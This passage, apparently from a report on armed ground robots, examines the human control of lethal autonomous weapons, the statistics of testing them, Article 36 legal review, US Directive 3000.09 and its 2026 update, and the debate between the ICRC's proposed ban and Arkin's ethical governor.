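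Border guns had a simple area limit because neither the gun nor the border moves. In 2006 the South Korean company Samsung Techwin presented the SGR-A1, a machine gun with day and thermal cameras for the edge of the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. South Korea tested it there in 2010. Some accounts describe a mode in which the gun could fire by itself, while the company said that a person in a command post had to give the order to fire. Both accounts could be true if the gun had such a mode but the army never switched it on.

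North Korean soldiers have crossed the Korean Demilitarized Zone to defect, so not everyone in it is an enemy. The argument for automatic fire was based on the assumption that everyone there must be, because almost nobody is allowed to enter. The SGR-A1 sentry robot could reportedly challenge an intruder and ask for a password, but a defector would not know it.

Israel began installing remotely fired machine guns in small towers along its fence with Gaza in about 2008. Soldiers in a control room watch the cameras and fire. Early press reports described plans to automate the firing later, but the army continued to require a soldier's approval. Israel also used the Guardium, a jeep-sized patrol vehicle that could watch a designated area for up to 103 hours. People called it autonomous mainly because it could drive itself, so readers can infer little about its weapons from the label. Palestinian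 farmers work land near the fence, so a person's location is a weaker clue to whether they are a threat there than in Korea. There is no well-documented case of either country's border guns firing at a person without a human order.

### Turrets that store target positions

A stored list of positions is an even tighter area limit. The Buria, a turret made by the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics, carries an American automatic grenade launcher. Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian-made Buria turret with 2 km engagement range*, reports that the turret can store data on up to 256 targets, operate "autonomously" for up to 48 hours, and place its grenades within about three metres at up to two kilometres. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Buria Turret Mounted on THeMIS Tracked Drone* reports that the operator only has to mark a point on a map or type in coordinates. UNITED24 Media reports that the turret, when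 mounted on a ground robot, can fire from cover with no direct view of the target.

The 48 hours probably refer to endurance, since Levytska also says that operators control the fire remotely, and Militarnyi reports that the turret switches targets on the operator's command. If so, a human is in the loop and the list of stored positions only saves time. The operator may still approve fire based on old information. For example, a mortar crew whose cellar was stored as position 140 yesterday may have left, and the turret would hit the cellar just as accurately if a family were sheltering there today.

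Long lists also make mistakes more likely. The Apache gunner in 1991 read the wrong line from a much shorter list of stored positions, and two American soldiers died. Each entry should therefore show who saw the target, when they saw it and when the entry expires, and the operator should have to get a fresh view of the place before firing. Some risk remains even then, because a grenade takes several seconds to fly two kilometres and can wound people about 15 metres from where it lands.

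Stored positions suit a bunker better than people on the move, because a position that is ten minutes old may be empty or have someone else in it. Yet Frontline Robotics now offers the Buria for use against the small Russian teams that slip through Ukrainian lines. Its business development chief, Mykyta Rozhkov, describes two operators, 20 to 50 kilometres away, driving the robot through strips of forest to stop them. News Anyway, which relays the interview from Business Insider, also says that the turrets are "driven autonomously", which is hard to reconcile with two operators driving the robot.

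### A gun that shoots at drones by itself

Ukraine's boldest claims about automatic fire concern aerial targets. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils AI-powered air defense turret, already shoots down Shahed UAVs* (2025) describes the Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret that software aims and fires. Its developers, quoted in Kyiv Post, say a crew only has to position it and supply radar data, and it then "detects, tracks, calculates the trajectory, and fires". Militarnyi's *Ukraine Forms Test Unit for Robotic Air Defense Systems* reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, set up a pilot unit to test modules that destroy aerial targets without human input.

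By August 2026 a battalion in the Sumy region had received a batch of robotic turrets. LB.ua's *Anti-aircraft machine gun battalion in Sumy Region receives batch of robotic turrets* (2026) reports the General Staff's claim that the turret did well in training against drones that exceed 300 km/h. A serviceman said the turret takes a fraction of a second to calculate how far ahead of the drone to aim, with an error of no more than a metre.

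An air force spokesman said turrets of this kind had shot down jet-powered drones near Kyiv but were no panacea. Their range is just over a kilometre and they need favourable conditions, according to an AFP report relayed by the Bulgarian site Таралеж. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) also lists short range and bad weather as weaknesses.

Similar guns are now mounted on ground robots. In June 2026 the 3rd Army Corps presented a robotic system that can track and engage aerial targets autonomously, Milwaukee Independent (2026) reports. 24 Канал describes an anti-aircraft gun with AI on a ground robot of the 60th Mechanised Brigade, which may be the same system. These reports describe what the machine can do, but a crew may still choose to approve every shot. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* describes another Ukrainian turret,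 whose software finds and tracks the drone before the operator confirms with one button. More than ten units use this turret.

The usual reason for leaving a person out of the decision to fire is speed. A drone flying at 300 km/h covers a kilometre in 12 seconds. A person can't aim as well as the software in that time, but can often press a button to approve the shot. At 800 km/h, the top speed Kyiv Post gives for the Sky Sentinel's targets, a drone covers the same distance in four or five seconds. The case for automating aiming is therefore stronger than the case for automating permission to fire, at least until several drones arrive at once.

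Limits are much easier to set for a robot that targets drones than for one that targets people. Drones carry no crew and can't surrender, so shooting the wrong one usually destroys only a machine. Radar can measure the features that set a fast attack drone apart, such as its height, speed and direction, but walking speed doesn't distinguish a soldier from a farmer. The sky is also an easier background, since the main program that Lenhard and colleagues tested missed far fewer drones against it than against buildings. An army can also order its own pilots out of a square kilometre of air far more easily than it can keep farmers out of their fields.

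Designers can also stop the barrel from pointing lower than, say, 15 degrees above the horizon. On flat ground, the gun then can't be aimed at a person standing in front of it, even if the software mistakes that person for a drone. This protection doesn't depend on the software recognising people, but no comparable limit exists for a gun meant to shoot at them.

This limit leaves the robot exposed to small attack drones, which often come in low, but a commander who lifts it puts people back in the line of fire. Either way, friendly drones and low-flying aircraft remain at risk, and bullets that miss may land kilometres away in a town.

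### Whether such limits amount to human control

Supporters of prior limits have a good argument that they can improve decisions. A commander who writes the order in the afternoon, with a lawyer, a map and recent drone footage, may well decide better than a tired operator who sees a pale shape at four in the morning and approves nearly every alert. Limits on time and area also stay in place when soldiers are frightened or angry. Armies already accept something similar with artillery, since an officer who orders ten minutes of fire on a crossroads doesn't consider each person there. If the order covers only tracked vehicles on one road for one hour, and a drone has just confirmed that the civilians have gone, an operator's approval might add very little.

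The objection to relying on limits set before the mission is that nobody decides about the particular person the robot shoots. Asaro, quoted by Devitt, says whoever verifies the target and initiates force must have time to deliberate, suitable training and good information. The commander may have met these requirements for the area but not for a man who walked into it later. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross worries that users can't easily anticipate or limit the effects of autonomous weapons, and wants people to be able to intervene and switch the weapons off in time.

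Artillery is a weaker precedent than it looks for controlling an armed robot by limiting where it may fire. An officer who shells a crossroads believes the enemy is there now. A robot's order to fire stays in force, and a person's arrival triggers the shot. A person's arrival also triggers an anti-personnel mine, and although the mine never leaves its spot, few people would say that the soldier who buried it controlled the explosion.

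The supporters seem to be right about vehicles on an emptied road, as long as the permission lasts only a short time. The objection is stronger for people on foot, because whether the law protects them often depends on events after the commander signs, such as a wound or a surrender.

Part of this dispute is factual, and a trial with the gun disabled could help settle it. The army would save the footage from every moment when the software would have fired within its limits. Operators would decide in real time whether to fire on the same alerts. Officers who had not written the order would then review each case, with all the information available at the time, and say whether they would have fired. Actors would have to play wounded soldiers, men surrendering and villagers, since a week of ordinary footage might include none.

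If the officers rejected the limited software's shots no more often than the operators' shots, and the operators had not simply approved everything, live approval would add little. If the officers rejected many more of the software's shots, the order would have failed to preserve the commander's judgment during the mission. The trial would need to be large, because even with no rejections, it would take about 300 would-be shots to be 95 percent confident that the true rejection rate was below one in 100.

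Even a perfect result would not satisfy those who think a person may kill someone only after deciding to kill that particular individual. In all 300 cases, the software would have fired before anyone had considered the man in the picture.

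## Testing, legal review and approval before fielding

A trial with the gun disabled is one of several checks an army can make before it issues an armed ground robot. In a careful programme, testers first measure how the robot performs, and ordinary crews then use it in realistic trials. Lawyers review it as a weapon, senior officials decide whether to approve it, and someone monitors its results after it reaches the front. The later checks rely heavily on the test results. Without them, a lawyer can review only a description of the robot, and an official who approves it because the lawyer was satisfied has no more evidence than the lawyer had.

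### What a test must vary

A demonstration for buyers will probably take place in good weather, with one man standing in an open field. An army also needs test results from conditions that cause cameras and crews to make errors.

| What to vary | Settings to include | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Close up, the longest distance at which the army will allow fire, and points between | Where the crew stops telling a soldier from a farmer |
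| Weather and time | Rain, fog, sunrise, a hot afternoon, a burning vehicle in view | People missed, and false alarms per hour |
| Clothing | Both armies' uniforms, farm clothes, heavy coats, a blanket | Whether labels or decisions change with the clothes |
| Civilians | None, one beside the target, several arriving halfway through | Whether anyone notices them before firing |
| Surrender and wounds | Raised hands, a sign, a dropped rifle, a man crawling or lying still | Seconds until the crew holds fire |
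| Link | Working, delayed, lost in one direction, cut during a burst | Rounds fired after the cut |

Actors can play all these people while the gun is disabled, and testers can fire live rounds at heated dummies. The testers should write down beforehand what counts as an error, or they may be tempted to decide afterwards that a man with his hands half raised wasn't surrendering.

Four distances, four kinds of weather, three kinds of clothing, three postures, civilians present or absent, and a good or bad link make 576 combinations of test settings. Software testers often test only enough combinations to cover every pair of settings at least once, which here might take about 20 trials. This is an efficient way to find faults that appear only under two conditions together, such as fog and long range, but 20 trials are too few to estimate reliably how often the robot will go wrong.

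### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose that a robot and its crew get through n trials without an error. If the true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n independent trials without an error, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, an army therefore needs about 3,000 trials without an error. A demonstration with 50 error-free trials shows only that the rate is probably below 6 percent. A robot that makes an error in 1 of every 100 encounters, on average, would pass that demonstration 61 percent of the time.

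One error doesn't make the target unreachable, but it raises the price.

| Errors during the test | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The test can also fail robots that meet the requirement. A robot with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, would make at least one error in 3,000 trials about a quarter of the time.

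These figures make most real tests look stronger than they are, because only trials in which a given error could occur help to bound its rate. If a crew correctly handles 2,940 enemy soldiers and 60 surrendering men, it has completed 3,000 trials without error. But only 60 of those trials could have revealed a shot at a surrendering man, so the upper bound on that error rate is 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 error-free trials with surrendering men.

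The trials also have to be independent, but trials from the same night share the weather, the place and often the actors. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is how strongly results within a group resemble each other. With 100 trials on each of 30 nights and a ρ of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as only about 275 independent trials, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 90. The desert vehicle test described earlier had this weakness, since its test images came from the same videos as its training images.

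Supporters of armed robots can point out that armies do not require an infantryman to make 3,000 perfect decisions before giving him a rifle. A comparison with soldiers would be fairer than an absolute target, but it would not require less testing. An army that wanted a good chance of telling an error rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 200 would need about 4,700 trials with soldiers and another 4,700 with robots.

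An army can often discover that a robot is bad, but it will seldom have time to prove that one is good enough. It therefore makes sense to rely as much as possible on protections that testers can check directly, such as a metal stop on the turret or a gun that locks when the signal is lost, and to restrict the robot's use where there is little evidence of how it performs.

### Trials with ordinary crews

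If a person decides when to fire, testing the software alone doesn't measure the chance of a wrongful shot. Testers should compare the crew without the software, the software by itself, and the two together. If the crew does worse with the software than without it, the army shouldn't issue the software for that task, however well it scored alone.

The trial should use typical soldiers at the end of a typical night, not the manufacturer's best pilots. The number of crews matters as well as the number of trials. If ten crews all pass, up to 26 percent of the army's crews could still fail according to the exact formula, because ten crews is a small sample no matter how many alerts each one sees.

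Users should also be involved before the design is finished, while a confusing screen can still be changed. If a crew first sees the screen in the final trial, the problem will probably just be explained in the manual. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports on an audit by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, which recommended that the American military bring testers in earlier, test in repeated rounds and collect continuous input from users. The Defense Department accepted seven of the 13 recommendations in full and five in part. The Navy rejected one that would have required its test plans to formalise user input, saying existing policy already covered it.

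### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The rule binds Russia, Ukraine and Britain. The United States has not joined the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

Lawyers reviewing a weapon traditionally ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military objective. A heavy machine gun passes easily. Reviewing the gun alone would miss the camera and software, which are the new part of an armed robot and influence whom the gun hits. The review should therefore cover the whole system, including how the army expects crews to use it.

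The words "in some or all circumstances" let the lawyers attach conditions. They might find the robot lawful in an evacuated trench line but unlawful in a village at night, or lawful only within the distance at which crews reliably recognised surrender in the trials. They need test data to set such conditions, so a review before testing can only be provisional.

Article 36 has considerable gaps. It doesn't require a state to publish its review or let outsiders check it. It also doesn't say how much a weapon has to change before it counts as new. If soldiers swap a robot's weapon station for one with different recognition software, the old review may no longer describe the robot they are using. It would be sensible to treat the modified robot as a new weapon, at least when the software affects the choice of target.

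### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has published unusually detailed rules for approving such weapons. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify what is appropriate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The primer adds that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

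A weapon must complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take. Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts.

Some weapons also need a senior review. Two of the department's under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve them before formal development. The vice chairman and two under secretaries, one of them different from the first pair, must approve them again before fielding. The table applies the directive's definitions to ground robots.

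| Robot | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds and tracks, but an operator selects every target | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same robot, with a mode in which it selects people by itself if the link fails | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| An operator supervises a gun that fires by itself at drones attacking the robot | No | The directive exempts supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles against equipment |
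| The same gun with nobody able to intervene | Yes | The exemption requires supervision |
| Software may fire at any person who enters a tree line | Yes | An operator has selected a class of targets, not particular ones |

The directive's exemptions from senior review also cover supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks by equipment, and non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical force. The Congressional Research Service writes that some semi-autonomous weapons need senior review, but the directive's text exempts them.

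The exemption in the second row of the table depends on the word "intended". It covers semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are "intended" to function autonomously. If the software can select people by itself but the army forbids crews to switch that function on, the maker may say that nobody intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that armies already field some weapons that are semi-autonomous only by policy, although the machines could do more. An assessor should ask whether the function is absent or just switched off.

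An operator may select a "specific target group" as a whole, but the limits of such a group are also uncertain. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and excludes a general type of tank. Just Security raises the question of whether drones sent against a formation may hunt for its tanks one by one if it scatters before they arrive. The same problem arises on the ground if an operator selects a squad and its members run into different houses, where software could easily select somebody else.

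Before fielding, the three officials have to verify that the tests and training support the human-judgment standard, that lawyers have completed their review, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The directive calls for unintended engagements to be at "acceptable levels" and states that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It sets no maximum error rate, so the officials have to decide how many unintended engagements are acceptable.

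The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. A law for fiscal year 2026 requires that Congress be notified of any waiver, the Congressional Research Service reports.

### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the military to adopt AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable, and it requires testing. It never mentions human judgment, so it gives the department no instruction on whether to keep that standard. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which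 an army could arguably do after a wrongful shot. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this clause to the Pentagon's legal battle with the AI company Anthropic, a dispute partly over the use of the company's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

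The 90 days ended on 3 September. News coverage from August and September mentions no published update. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the department must tell the congressional defence committees about a change within 30 days but need not publish the new text. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best available guide, and a buyer or ally should ask the department whether it still applies.

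The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and its senior review exists to approve or reject autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may describe what the military has done so far.

### The Senate's proposals

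Senators have tried to put some of these rules into law. NOTUS reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgment. It would also require the department to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he saw a chance for Congress to put human decisions about force into law.

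Senator Mark Kelly's separate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would change who approves a weapon by requiring the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision. Before certification, an independent team would try to defeat the weapon under jamming and broken communications. The director would also have 18 months to publish testing standards, including standards for how well people and machines perform together.

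Giving this power to the chief tester is an improvement, since the tester has less reason than a programme's sponsor to want the weapon in service. But the bill requires human supervision and the power to stop an attack only "when appropriate given system design", so a designer could leave out the stop button and argue that the design makes one inappropriate.

Neither proposal is a safe basis for planning. The defence bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it. Its final version was still unsettled in October, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, which discusses a different provision of the bill. The text on Kelly's website leaves the bill number and committee blank, so it shows only the start of the legislative process.

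### When a software update needs a new test

Approval applies to the version of the robot that testers evaluated. Frontline Robotics, which makes the Buria turret, says it changes its products up to 20 times a month, which at most means a change about every 36 hours. If a trial takes five minutes, 3,000 trials take 250 hours. Testing around the clock for 36 hours would allow 432 trials, and even if the robot made no errors, the results would only show an error rate below about 1 in 140.

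The company has good reasons to move fast. An enemy can make last month's radio useless by changing its jamming, and delaying a fix for a known fault keeps faulty equipment in use. Many of the 20 changes may also be minor or affect different products. It makes sense to ask which tests each change could invalidate.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A stronger bracket or a new battery | Aiming and safety checks |
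| New radio or relay software | All link-loss tests |
| A new camera, lens or contrast setting | Recognition tests and crew trials |
| Retrained recognition software | All recognition tests, since retraining can alter the response to any scene, and a sample of crew trials |
| A new screen layout or alert threshold | Crew trials |
| Any code or wiring that can fire the gun | The full safety test |
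| A new type of target, or a move from trenches to villages | Tests for that use, legal review and approval |

Directive 3000.09 similarly requires testers to confirm after a change that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. A new operating state, such as a mode in which the robot tracks people while it drives, needs its own tests. If the change alters the transitions between states, for instance by letting the robot go from "link lost" to "armed", the whole system may need testing again. A previously approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

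Recorded footage makes frequent testing more practical. A computer can run new recognition software on thousands of stored scenes overnight and list every scene the old version handled better. But developers who correct each failure will gradually fit the software to those recordings, so testers should keep some recordings secret from them. Stored footage also can't show what a new camera would have recorded or how a crew would react.

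Recent Pentagon rules require human review of some AI-generated code but aim to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that software guidance in force since 8 September 2026 treats code written by AI as unverified and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on 28 September, bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It also sets a target of completing legal reviews within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, and allows interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected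 copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, so the memo's exact terms need checking.

The memo's approach seems reasonable for a gun that shoots only at drones, because a delay may leave a base undefended. It would be a poor model for robots that fire at people. Usually nobody knows whether a retrained program creates new risk until someone has tested it, and the engineers best able to guess often work for the company that wants to release it.

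### Monitoring after issue

The directive requires a system for detecting changes in a weapon's surroundings, data and use that could cause it to fail. A robot can become less reliable even if its software stays the same, for example when the season changes, the enemy wears different coats or villagers return.

Combat logs can add to the evidence from testing, but only if someone notices the errors. If investigators would discover only one wrongful shot in four, then 3,000 engagements with no wrongful shots discovered can't rule out an error rate of 4 in 1,000. Kelly's bill would help by requiring reports of near misses and of cases where the software selected the wrong target but nobody fired. It would model this system on aviation safety reporting and give operators a way to raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

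An army should also decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the robot. Suppose it approved an error rate of 1 in 1,000 engagements and has since recorded 500 engagements. If the approved rate were true, the chance of three or more errors would be about 1.4 percent, so three errors would be strong evidence that the robot is worse than the tests suggested. But each error may kill someone, so waiting for the third would be hard to defend. After the first error, the army should at least suspend that software version until someone has found the cause.

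### The Accountability Office's ten projects

A GAO report of 14 October 2026 offers rare evidence on whether American programmes follow their own guidance. The office surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ. The projects include weapons and tools that identify targets, process surveillance or support tactical decisions. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project after it entered use.

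The GAO selected only ten projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from 7 to 65 percent of all projects. Some of the ten were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know about monitoring. Six teams had identified risks, which could be good news, since every weapon has risks and the other four teams may not have looked. The answers don't measure how often an armed robot fires at the wrong person.

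The staffing findings are firmer because they are simple counts. The Pentagon division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The department agreed to address the staffing needs and give the council a charter but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Hegseth had argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

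### British and Ukrainian practice

British military lawyers carry out Article 36 reviews, but the government does not publish the individual results. Senior officers in the Ministry of Defence are also responsible for its use of AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes work on governance, risk management, training and accountability. Such arrangements can establish who has to answer for a system, but they do not show outsiders how a particular armed robot performed at night.

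Ukraine does much of its testing at the front, as with the robot that carries two rifles. Little is publicly known about how it reviews the legality of such weapons. Under the American directive, a combat trial would probably count as fielding because the robot is in operational use, so any senior review would have to come before the trial.

No test range can fully reproduce the jamming, mud and frightened people found in combat. Ukraine also has a strong argument against waiting, since keeping a useful robot on the range may leave an infantryman in the trench instead. This argument is strongest for a robot whose operator selects every target and can see enough to decide. It is weaker for software that selects people as targets, because measuring its errors in combat means letting it make them. Those measurements may not be accurate either, since investigators cannot ask the people killed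 whether they were about to surrender.

An army can collect much of the same evidence with less danger by running the recognition software in the background during combat. This resembles the trial with the gun disabled, except that the operator fires as usual and never sees the software's labels. Reviewers can also compare the software's choices with what the crew later learned about the people in view. An army whose robots together had ten usable encounters a night would collect 3,000 in ten months, but only if the makers did not change the software during that time.

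## Which uses to forbid: the dispute over robots that fire at people by themselves

Tests can measure how often an armed robot fires at the wrong person, but they can't settle whether an army should ever let a robot choose a person to fire at. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that forbids this. The United States and Russia, among others, think existing law is enough. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that robots could eventually obey that law better than frightened soldiers do.

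The argument is still mostly about weapons that armies could soon have. In August, neither the United Nations nor the ICRC could confirm that anyone had used a weapon that targets people without human intervention, Burkhalter reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (2026). Activists say that drones have already targeted people this way in a few places, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner.

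### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. Cordula Droege, a senior lawyer there, described the aim as a treaty with red lines that nobody may cross, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

In a working paper for the August 2026 expert talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and limiting the others to "military objectives by nature". The word "used" means the ban would also cover an anti-drone gun whose crew turned it on infantry. "By nature" comes from Additional Protocol I, under which an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a farmhouse becomes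 one through use when soldiers fight from it and may stop being one when they leave.

The best argument for banning robots that fire at people by themselves is that the ban fits what machines can perceive. A tank's legal status seldom changes, so a camera has a fair chance of recognising it as a lawful target. A person may lose protection by picking up a rifle and regain it by raising his hands, and software would have to track each change. The rule is also simple enough for a tired lieutenant to apply, because he doesn't have to estimate an error rate.

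Since 2021 the ICRC has also asked for limits on how long, where and on what scale the permitted weapons operate. It wants them used only away from civilians, with a person able to intervene. The table applies the whole proposal to ground robots.

| Use | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drives itself with supplies or wounded soldiers | Allowed | It attacks nothing |
| An operator approves each shot at a person | Allowed | A person selects the target |
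| The gun fires by itself at attack drones | Allowed within limits | The target is military by nature |
| The gun fires by itself at tanks and armoured carriers | Allowed within limits | The target is military by nature |
| The gun fires by itself at pickups, motorcycles or an occupied house | Forbidden | These are military only through their use |
| The gun fires by itself at people on foot | Forbidden | It targets people directly |

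Almost everything that Ukrainian soldiers report doing with armed ground robots would remain lawful. The main use lost would be guarding a tree line against infantry while the enemy jams the robot's link. That matters in Ukraine because DevDroid has a similar job in mind for its future robots.

The proposal removes most of the recognition problem, but some cases remain awkward. A shop-bought camera drone that spots for artillery is arguably military only because of how it is used, so a strict reading of the proposal would stop the gun from firing at it automatically. An armoured carrier is military by nature, but it may be full of wounded men, and the people inside die even if the gun targets only the vehicle.

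The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply. Any recognition program becomes unpredictable when the scene is unfamiliar enough, as the drone detector did when it missed 99.9 percent of the drones in a new dataset. A ban on every program with that weakness might also rule out automatic fire at tanks. To be workable, the ban would have to specify the tests a weapon must pass and the conditions in which it may operate.

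### The case for relying on existing law

Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States' delegate asked for more work on how existing rules apply, and for states to voluntarily share information about their own practice. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript with some errors.

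Their case is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. A commander who sends a robot that can't tell farmers from soldiers into a village already breaks the law, whatever technology the robot uses. A ban on a type of weapon would also apply in an empty trench line, where the weapon might do no harm to civilians, and it would still apply in 20 years even if the software had become very good. A treaty also needs to include the states most able to build these weapons. Singapore's delegate at the same meeting called binding rules the gold standard for many, but said a treaty would hardly be effective without those states.

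Supporters of this approach would use guidance to fill in the detail. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, UNIDIR has written a field manual with realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, and legal questions for each. The United States also launched a non-binding political declaration on military AI in 2023, which dozens of states have endorsed.

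Under existing law, an operator who sees a pale shape through a thermal sight at night must check what he can, and hold fire if he still doubts that the person is a lawful target. The law is much less help to a commander who lets a robot fire by itself along a 200-metre tree line for an hour. He has to verify his targets, but the treaty doesn't specify whether a check made an hour earlier counts, how often the software may be wrong or when he must look again, so two competent military lawyers could give him opposite advice.

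American diplomats seem to accept part of this. Their delegate said the expert group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to these weapons, and when an army should review a modified system. The answers can't be obvious if the group needs years to find them. Defenders of existing law can fairly reply that it has never set an error rate for artillery either, and that a vague treaty would be no improvement. Under a duty to exercise "context-appropriate" judgement, the commander at the tree line still wouldn't know whether he may let the robot fire at people by itself. The ICRC's rule on people would forbid him to do so.

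### Arkin's argument for a more lawful robot

Arkin begins with a US Army mental-health survey from Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines reported damaging property, or hitting or kicking a civilian, when it wasn't necessary. Fear, anger and exhaustion make such acts more likely. A soldier who hesitates may die, so he shoots at a movement in a doorway. Arkin points out that an army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target, even if someone shoots at it first.

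He designed a piece of software for this purpose, which he called an ethical governor. In outline it works as follows.

1. The robot's other software identifies a target and proposes to fire.
2. The governor compares the proposal with a list of prohibitions that programmers have taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.
3. It also checks that the robot's orders call for this attack.
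4. If the proposal passes both checks, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that should do the least harm to civilians. Otherwise it blocks the shot.

Arkin is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He has said he would support a moratorium on such weapons until they can follow the law at least as well as soldiers do. He also expected the weapons to work beside soldiers on narrow missions.

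The governor depends on the labels it receives, so it can block a shot at a surrendering man only if the recognition software has labelled him as surrendering. None of the programs described earlier tried to recognise surrender or wounds, and the one tested on desert vehicles did badly just beyond the distances in its training images. Arkin's condition is not met for people on foot at night. It may be closer to being met when the targets are attack drones against an open sky, but a drone can't surrender, so an army doesn't need a governor to check for that.

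Arkin's point about fear has also become somewhat less persuasive. A robot's operator ten kilometres away won't die if he waits, so a remotely fired robot already has the advantage Arkin wanted. It is fairer to compare software with a tired crew at a screen than with a terrified infantryman in a doorway. Software would still react faster than that crew, keep working through jamming and never get sleepy. These advantages are real, but they are weaker grounds for letting it choose whom to kill.

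A robot's restraint isn't guaranteed either. An army that has paid tens of thousands of dollars for a robot may well program it to defend itself. In September 2026 Türkiye said for the record that it reads the experts' new text on autonomous weapons as allowing autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to another automatic UN transcript. A robot programmed to protect itself from approaching people could easily be more dangerous to them than a nervous sentry.

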